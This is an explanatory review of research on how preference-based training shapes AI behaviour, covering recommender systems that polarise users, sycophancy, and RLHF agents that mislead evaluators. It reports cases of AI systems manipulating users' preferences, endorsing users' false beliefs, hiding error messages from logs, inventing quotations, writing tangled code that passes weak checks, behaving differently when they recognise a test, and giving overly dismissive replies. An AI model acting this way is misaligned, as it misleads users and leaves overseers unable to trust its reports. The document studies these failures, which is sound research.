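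Judging by a fixed set of preferences can also favour changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and score it −10 at every step. Initial reward counts only the scores Derek would give before he changes, so it favours making him a poet and pushing him to remain one for as long as the process runs.

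### User tampering in recommender systems

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a simulation to show how an algorithm can discover this kind of influence without anyone describing it in advance. The paper models a system that recommends news and earns reward when the user clicks. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's later interests. The system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

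The definition of exploitation compares two policies, while Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to a person with and without the system. A recommender that radicalises people while showing what it would have shown anyway influences them in Carroll's sense but isn't exploiting tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish user tampering from tampering with a reward function. In user tampering, the rule "one click, one point" stays the same, and the system changes the user, who is part of its environment.

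Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five types of user, "strong left", initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of centrist and right-wing ones. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses the recommender about 0.3 expected clicks at first, but doing it enough times can raise the expected clicks from every later left-wing article by up to 0.35.

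Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action by trial and error. They used the simple form of the algorithm because it provably converges on the best policy. They then ran 10,000 test episodes for each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for a quarter, despite the low click rate, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, got articles that matched his initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who weren't included in training.

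A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, achieved a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the training kept converging on tampering even though other policies scored about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also accidentally polarised its partisan users. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a recommender that never polarised anyone would score.

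The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, drawing loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They found that a standard algorithm will use such an effect if one exists. As they acknowledge, this is much weaker evidence about how the problem would appear with real users.

### Teaching and therapy change people too

A total ban on influence would rule out much that people want. A good maths tutor, for example, changes how pupils judge proofs. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". They cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, and view a medical treatment more favourably when its results are described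 as survival rates instead of death rates. On this view, even asking someone which of two answers they prefer may change their preferences a little.

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows an assistant to persuade Taylor into either one.

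Such agreement is probably rare. The rule counts the preferences of every version of the person that some policy could produce, including those that only a manipulative policy would. If a tutor could in principle turn a pupil into someone who despises mathematics, that hypothetical pupil's objection is enough to rule out the lessons. Kanwal and Tran also criticize the rule because it would often recommend inaction in practice.

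Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, and their examples support this if a solution means a universal formula. But each example shows only that an objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real people, whose reactions nobody has measured in these terms. The argument from Bob and Diana also depends on leaving out most of what people would use to tell the two cases apart, such as whether the system lied. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't realistically collect everything relevant. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

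### Telling legitimate influence from illegitimate

One approach is to ask the person. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Paul and Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew (2022) objects that the nudge may have corrupted that judgement, and requires the person to approve both before and after. That protects Bob, and also Derek, who would regret being a poet. It seems to forbid nudging Diana, but even when tired she might approve, because Pettigrew asks for people's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times.

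People also have views about whether AI should influence them at all. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that can express this wish only indirectly, and they suggest letting a person score changes in cognitive state as well as the system's actions.

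Another approach is to judge influence by the means used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that works covertly or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. These distinctions could separate a trainer who openly reminds Diana of her plans from a feed that quietly radicalises Bob, which the scores alone could not do. But there are borderline cases, and researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation in practice.

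Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes them. The changes should keep the person's short-term wants and deeper values from diverging, win their endorsement on reflection, rest on accurate beliefs, avoid manipulation and leave them more capable. To test for endorsement, they measure how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by their *final* preferences, and require this to stay below a set tolerance. This test alone has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob is delighted. Protecting him would depend on the other limits, especially the one on accurate beliefs. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and someone would still have to set the tolerances and find ways to measure these quantities.

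*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment in a way that could be applied to real conversations. An interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Changing behaviour, deferring to the AI or losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS hasn't been disempowered. It is hard to know what a person's own values are, particularly if the assistant has been helping to form them, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

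One study used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which was the most common form of severe disempowerment potential. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers note that this could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, but it also means that a high rating is poor evidence that the influence was legitimate.

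## How does a taste for agreement among raters become sycophancy in the model?

A model can win approval by agreeing with people even if their preferences never change. Many people like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings may learn *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgement requires otherwise.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave an early demonstration of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their multiple-choice tests, a fictional user introduced themselves in a way that revealed their views on politics, philosophy or language research. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that user would like, and larger models did so more. But real users seldom state their views so clearly, and many questions of politics or philosophy have no agreed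 right answer, so agreeing with the user did not necessarily mean giving a wrong one.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five publicly available assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised the same poem, argument or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also frequently accepted a user's misattribution of a famous poem, although each could name the right poet when asked directly.

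All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers examined some of it, taking 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

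Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of approval. The effect was modest, since no single feature shifted a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

To test agreement directly against truth, the researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also usually chose the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging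 beliefs attributed to somebody else and had no internet access, so some of their errors probably came from ignorance rather than a liking for agreement.

Optimising against such a reward model did not make every kind of sycophancy worse, so a taste for agreement in the data evidently becomes sycophancy only under some conditions. When Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, deference to suggested answers and repetition of users' mistakes both fell. They fell further when the researchers first showed the reward model a request for truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repetition of mistakes increased.

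### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what those conditions are. They consider prompts $x$ that convey a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy of a policy is its average rate of endorsement over these prompts:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big].$$

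If $s = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{s\,r(x,y)}\big].$$

Each response gets a weight of $e^{s\,r(x,y)}$, and $Z$ is the average weight. The new rate of agreement is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A\,e^{sr}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives the main theorem:

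$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{s\,r}\big)}{Z}.$$

When the starting model's agreeing responses to a prompt have higher weights, on average, than its correcting ones, the covariance is positive and sycophancy on that prompt rises. Sycophancy falls when the agreeing responses have the lower average weight.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. The starting model agrees 30% of the time. Agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.5, and $s = 2$. The weights are $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so after training the model agrees with probability

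$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54.$$

The model now tells most people who ask that they are right, although it began with the correct answer 70% of the time.

If $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the theorem reduces to

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

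The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is torn between the two answers and close to zero when it is nearly certain. A model that agrees only 1% of the time, because it is confident about the facts, rises to just 2.7% under the same rewards. Shapira and colleagues say that confidence "effectively eliminates" the amplification. That holds for moderate optimisation, but the same reward gap can overcome even a confident model if training pushes hard enough:

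| Agreement before training | After, with $s = 2$ | After, with $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

These are the rates for an ideal optimiser. A real training run may rarely sample an answer that the model gives one time in a thousand.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{sr}$ is roughly $1 + sr$, and the change is approximately

$$s\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

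where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. This is the *mean-gap condition*: on a given prompt, a little optimisation increases sycophancy if agreement scores higher on average. In the muscle example the approximation predicts a rise of 21 percentage points, against a true rise of about 24.

Under stronger optimisation, the type of response with the higher average score can become less common, because the exponential gives so much weight to the very best responses. Suppose agreement always scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth is so clear that it scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 to 0.3. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 34% at $s = 0.5$, but falls to 7% at $s = 2$ because the clear corrections become much more likely. Strong optimisation can also favour agreement when corrections score better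 on average, if a few endorsements of the mistake are exceptionally charming.

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by generating $N$ responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. For this method, called best-of-$N$, the exact change is

$$N \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters. If agreement always outscores correction, by however small a margin, the muscle example ends in a correction only when all $N$ responses are corrections. Agreement then rises from 30% to 51% with two responses, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

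### From the annotators to the reward

Optimisation only amplifies a preference that the reward model already has. To find where this comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which an annotator chooses between a response that endorses the user's mistake and one that corrects it. In the Bradley–Terry model the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first response. The annotators' bias on a prompt is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs:

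$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. If the reward model has unlimited data and can fit the preferences exactly, its mean reward gap equals $B(x)$. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example would arise if annotators chose the agreeing response 62% of the time.

Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. If the reward model can't fit the preferences exactly, even a positive bias may not produce a positive gap, but Shapira and colleagues prove that it does whenever the bias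 is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

Balancing the data politically wouldn't remove a bias towards agreement. Annotators may favour an answer that flatters a left-wing user on one prompt and an answer that flatters a right-wing user on the next. A reward model trained on both would learn to score agreement with the user highly, whatever the user's politics.

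Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias toward agreement. An annotator may find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's mistaken belief, or may share it and so think the reply that endorses it is better. They conjecture, but don't test, that if the second reason matters, people will be more biased when they rate replies to their own prompts, as users do when they click thumbs-up.

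A sycophantic model may only be exploiting a fixed bias, like a model that wins approval by being wordy. The derivation keeps the preference probabilities $P$ fixed, and the result would be the same if the annotators never read the trained model's output. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that training has rewarded a model for changing people's standards.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

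Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took their questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, which draws on collections such as TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In each prompt, the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts, then compared the average reward scores of the two groups.

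The three reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three, so the larger models were no better. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. They applied best-of-$N$ to a separate model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. After reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic overall.

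The best-of-$N$ result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers sorted the prompts using responses from different models. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the instructions to agree may also have produced warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how large the gaps are and how unsure the starting model is on each prompt.

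### How strong is the taste for agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since argued, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, that people like agreement less than is usually claimed. They used an AI grader to rate how far each response agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models' answers; and Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. The last two columns of the table give the gap between "more" and "less" for two kinds of claim.

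| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is right. The three groups of raters differ on claims that deserve correction. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured resistance. A taste for unwarranted agreement therefore depends on who does the rating and what they think their job is, and it need not appear in every dataset.

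But the small percentages in the table don't by themselves show that optimisation against these ratings would be harmless, because a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model. When the two HH-RLHF responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. As a rough illustration, if that rate held for false beliefs, the reward gap would be about 0.35, and a model that starts at 30% agreement would reach 47% with $s = 2$ and 94% with $s = 10$.

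Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe another way that harmless-looking data could lead to sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly reward agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It could then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The derivation by Shapira and colleagues doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes that the reward model fits the preferences on each prompt separately.

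Replacing human raters with AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write criteria for an AI judge to mark responses on 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on these criteria and another on criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference had been only about 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end the copy trained on the attractive value was more sycophantic for all 20 values.

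The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. So the experiment shows that an AI judge can pass on a taste for agreement, but gives little idea of how often developers' own judges do.

### Penalising agreement

If agreement earns too much reward, developers could subtract some. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, on condition that it is no more sycophantic than the starting model. They prove that there is exactly one such policy for each prompt, and that ordinary RLHF will find it if the reward for prompts with a false belief becomes

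$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Agreement and correction then both score 0.5, and the model still agrees 30% of the time. Because a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, the researchers also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ for all false-belief prompts, which prevents an increase only on average. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

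Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when users only hint at their views and a neutral reply can look like a soft endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so developers need a way to identify those cases during training. A developer who could do this for every prompt could simply reward correct answers. The penalty is most useful when developers can check the facts for only some prompts and hope the model will also avoid sycophancy on the rest. Even then, it is designed to stop training from adding sycophancy, so any sycophancy already in the starting model remains.

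### What the starting model contributes

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They concluded that pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) and training on example answers probably contribute, which is plausible because both kinds of text presumably contain plenty of polite agreement. But they measured sycophancy after both stages, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it, and this didn't happen.

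The Meta training experiment also suggests that some sycophancy may come from the starting model. The small Llama agreed inappropriately about 38% of the time after training with a neutral judge, and the value-based criteria moved the average only a point or two either way, so most of its sycophancy came from something other than the choice of criteria. That source was not necessarily pretraining, because the researchers began with a version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from approval can clearly amplify sycophancy, but these studies don't establish how much of a finished model's sycophancy it causes.

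### How sycophantic are current models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts written to draw out unwarranted agreement, using tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure. The newest included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models gave in 34% of the time to users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

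Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the average sycophancy rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Many assistants now keep such information, which gives them more hints about what each user would like to hear. Since the prompts are deliberately difficult and the users invented, the rates don't measure how often real users encounter sycophancy. The spread between models suggests that developers can make it rare, at least on tests of this kind.

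Companies' own reports are harder to compare. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only agreement would count some of those replies as progress. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users and on evading restrictions but none headed sycophancy, although other tests in the card may touch on it.

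Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether audits of such models overstate or understate the sycophancy that users encounter.

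## Does RLHF teach models to mislead the people who check their work?

Sycophancy gets high ratings because raters like agreement. But even a rater who cares only about whether the work is right can reward bad work if they can't see all of it or don't have time to check it. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands on a computer and leave its user only a log to rate the job from.

### Rating the log instead of the work

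Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards in that position. Let $s$ be everything that happens while the agent works, and $G(s)$ its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only part of it, $O(s)$, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened. They rate the job by its expected value under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

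A reward model fitted to enough of these ratings learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, how good the job looks. Reinforcement learning then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the jobs the policy does, but the designers want to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The attempt works half the time. The log normally records successes and errors, but the agent can suppress the error messages by adding a few characters to its command. The user values the drivers alone at 1 and the drivers plus CUDA at 11. A failed attempt lowers the total to −4 if the error is in the log, and to −5 if the agent hid it, because the user dislikes concealment.

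Suppose only the drivers appear in the log. The user thinks the agent is equally likely to have never tried CUDA (worth 1) or to have hidden a failure (worth −5), so they rate this log at −2, the average of the two. That is still better than the −4 for an honest error message.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
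| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent looks better than the truly best policy because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more.

A little suspicion doesn't remove the incentive to conceal failures. If the user assigns probability $q$ to concealment when the log doesn't mention CUDA, they value that log at $1 - 6q$. They rate the honest log higher only when this value is below −4, which requires $q$ to be above 5/6. Even a user who thinks that four in five such logs conceal a failure still rewards concealment.

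An overly suspicious user can also push the agent toward a worse choice. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Stopping is worth 1, but a user who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values it at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly, so the agent looks better if it tries. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for cases like this, where the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it.

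They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong here. Define a job's overestimation error as $\max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and its underestimation error as $\max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. If $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are their averages under a policy, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Moving from the second to the first raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. Either $\bar E^+$ has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ has gone down, which is overjustification, or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

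The theorem is about ideal optimisers with unlimited data, so it doesn't show how often real training leads to the same outcome. It also assumes that the evaluator interprets logs in a fixed way. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would make no systematic mistake for the agent to exploit. The model's other assumptions favour RLHF. The evaluator makes the best possible use of what they see, and the agent can't lie about results, as an AI system managing someone's savings might by reporting gains that don't exist. Lang and colleagues also show, with a simulated evaluator, that training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes find the right policy.

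### The experiment with real evaluators

For work that is either right or wrong, the overestimation error is the chance that an output is wrong and the evaluator approves it. If training raises approval without changing accuracy, evaluators must be approving more wrong outputs, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Wen and colleagues measured this with human evaluators.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly around 5,000 tokens. The researchers gave the model the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and it had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the questions and a coding model of the same size for the programs, and first trained each on examples.

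They then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards. For questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another on Chatbot Arena users' votes. For programs, the reward came from the two easy tests described earlier, which imitated how people check code.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to the questions. They had the passage and three minutes per question, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

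| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on trickier problems.

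Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question settings and for 90% in the programming one, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The p-values were 0.003 for both question settings, but 0.049 for programs, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. People also didn't try less hard with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on questions from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

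After reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more evidence, much of it invented. When asked about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of figures about the British and Australian economies. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also fabricated evidence before reinforcement learning, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and people noticed.

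The trained model's wrong programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but its clear layout let the evaluator spot the bug at once.

The evaluators' verdicts played no part in the model's reward, so training can't have rewarded it for changing their standards.

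Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded actual correctness. Accuracy went up, and evaluators approved wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The control is harder to interpret for question answering, because nothing rewarded the model for explaining itself well. Its arguments were unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

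The researchers also tried to catch the problem automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed code. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF, which suggests that detectors tested on planted deception may miss deception that training produces by accident.

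### The model had not read the story

The importance of these results depends on the claim that they came from a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll has worked on training from user feedback. They planned to build on the experiment and started by reproducing its question-answering training run with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

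Then they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues found a likely reason in the code. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of a typical one. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's response, but no part of the story.

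So the model usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one. A fabricated quotation cost nothing, because nothing in the training loop could compare it with the text. About the only thing left to improve was how convincing the argument sounded. (Wen and colleagues' control suggests that the model could still have learned something. Rewarded for correct answers, it became more accurate, presumably from the same shortened stories.)

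Chandna and colleagues then switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, so they could give the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before choosing its answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, compared with about 52% to about 50% in the original.

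### How much does the rerun overturn?

The rerun changed several things at once, so the researchers also tried the new model and instructions with the old shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as they defined it. The comparison supports their conclusion that the full story made a very large difference to accuracy. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was *entirely* responsible for the reward hacking, because the hacking stopped while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped stop it, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

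Their definition is also narrower than the original worry. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. On that view, a model whose arguments get more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance would count as misleading, even without a drop in accuracy.

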